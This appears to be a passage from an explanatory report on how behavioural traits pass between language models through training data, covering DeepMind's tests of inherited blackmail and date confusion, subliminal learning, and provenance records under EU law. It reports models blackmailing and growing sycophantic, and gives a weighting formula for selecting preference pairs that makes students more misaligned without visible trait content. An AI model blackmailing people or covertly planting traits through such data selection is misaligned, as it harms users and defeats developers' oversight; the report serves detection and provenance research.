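Developers have the same problem with ordinary SFT data. Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety properties to pretraining and SFT, but the obvious remedy, filtering the SFT data, often worked surprisingly poorly. Its interpretability team listed seven possible reasons and tested them on three "hereditary" traits: blackmail, negative emotion and date confusion (doubting that the year is really 2026).

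| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait pass the filter and generalize | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, in the team's view |
| The data marks the model as Gemini, so it takes on traits that pretraining text associates with Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model learns a whole character that fits the responses, including traits they don't show | Still possible, with mild support |
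| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so habits from pretraining fill the gap | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion, possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion |

The main evidence comes from holding the prompts fixed and changing which model answered them. The experiment used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Olmo's original data, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. For blackmail and date confusion, the students' scores broadly followed their teachers', which rules out explanations based only on the prompts or only on pretraining.

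Date confusion followed the same pattern as role-playing and blackmail. The trait disappeared when the team replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, but deleting those prompts changed almost nothing. Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the mix, raised the blackmail rate when every other response came from Olmo's data. The team had selected those prompts because one of the two answers was a refusal, so a filter for blackmail would probably not have removed them.

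The team gave two reasons to doubt that subliminal learning was the explanation. First, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different parameters. Second, the students weren't simple copies of their teachers, as they showed less date confusion but more blackmail. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between different models, which weakens the first reason. But that transfer was usually small in their number experiments, and Gemini's responses are full of meaningful text, so milder examples or a learned character remain more plausible explanations.

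Under all of the surviving explanations, changing the teacher is a better option for a developer than deleting examples. Blank and colleagues likewise recommend taking preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Inheritance can also be useful. The Google DeepMind team points out that once a teacher has gained a good behavior through RL, passing it on to later models becomes easier.

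### What a provenance record would need

To trace a trait's origin beyond the training stage that introduced it, a developer needs to know how each training example was produced. The cases above suggest recording five things.

| Record for each example | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote it, down to the checkpoint | Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed or didn't, depending on who had answered the same prompts |
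| The full prompt, including any part removed before training | The number sequences came from a teacher whose prompt said that it loved cats |
| The writer's own training, including its rewards | The goblins led back to a reward in an earlier model's RL |
| Whether the student imitated it, preferred it or rejected it | Reversing the labels moved sycophancy from 35% to 0.6% |
| Any model that selected or scored it | Selection and scoring can pass on a trait by themselves |

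The last item is easy to overlook. The method in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* leaves every response as it was and only selects among existing preference pairs. It gives each pair a weight

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)],

where y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x, y⁻ the rejected one, and s a system prompt that describes the trait. The weight is high if the system prompt makes a model favor the preferred response more strongly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on high-weight pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs did. None of the responses' writers need have had the trait.

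In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher can therefore pass on a trait without writing any of the text, and a record of which model wrote it would list only the student. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, after screening the text for mentions of bears.

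European law already requires a small part of such a record. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers of general-purpose models must name any model on the market whose outputs they used to generate training data, and link to that model's own summary if there is one. A reader could follow these links to trace a trait's possible route back through several generations of models. Developers must also give information about unreleased models they used this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

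The template is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and it protects trade secrets, so it doesn't call for details of individual examples. A summary of Olmo 3's training could name both Qwen models without showing which one wrote the preferred responses. A summary for GPT-5.5 could disclose that OpenAI's own models wrote some of the data but omit the Nerdy prompt and its reward.

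When records are missing, researchers can look for a trait in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that best explains a set of preference pairs. It detected sycophancy and misalignment in the selected pairs and almost always returned generic prompts for random ones. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes fine-tuning one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and looking for what the resulting parameter changes have in common. This requires knowing that the datasets came from one teacher, so it still depends on a basic provenance record.

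Even a complete record would only show which teachers could have passed on a trait. To find out whether one of them did, a developer would have to replace its responses with another model's and retrain, as Google DeepMind did. This is feasible for SFT and DPO data, where the developer chose the teachers, but much harder for pretraining, because web crawls contain machine-written pages that aren't labeled with the model or prompt that produced them.
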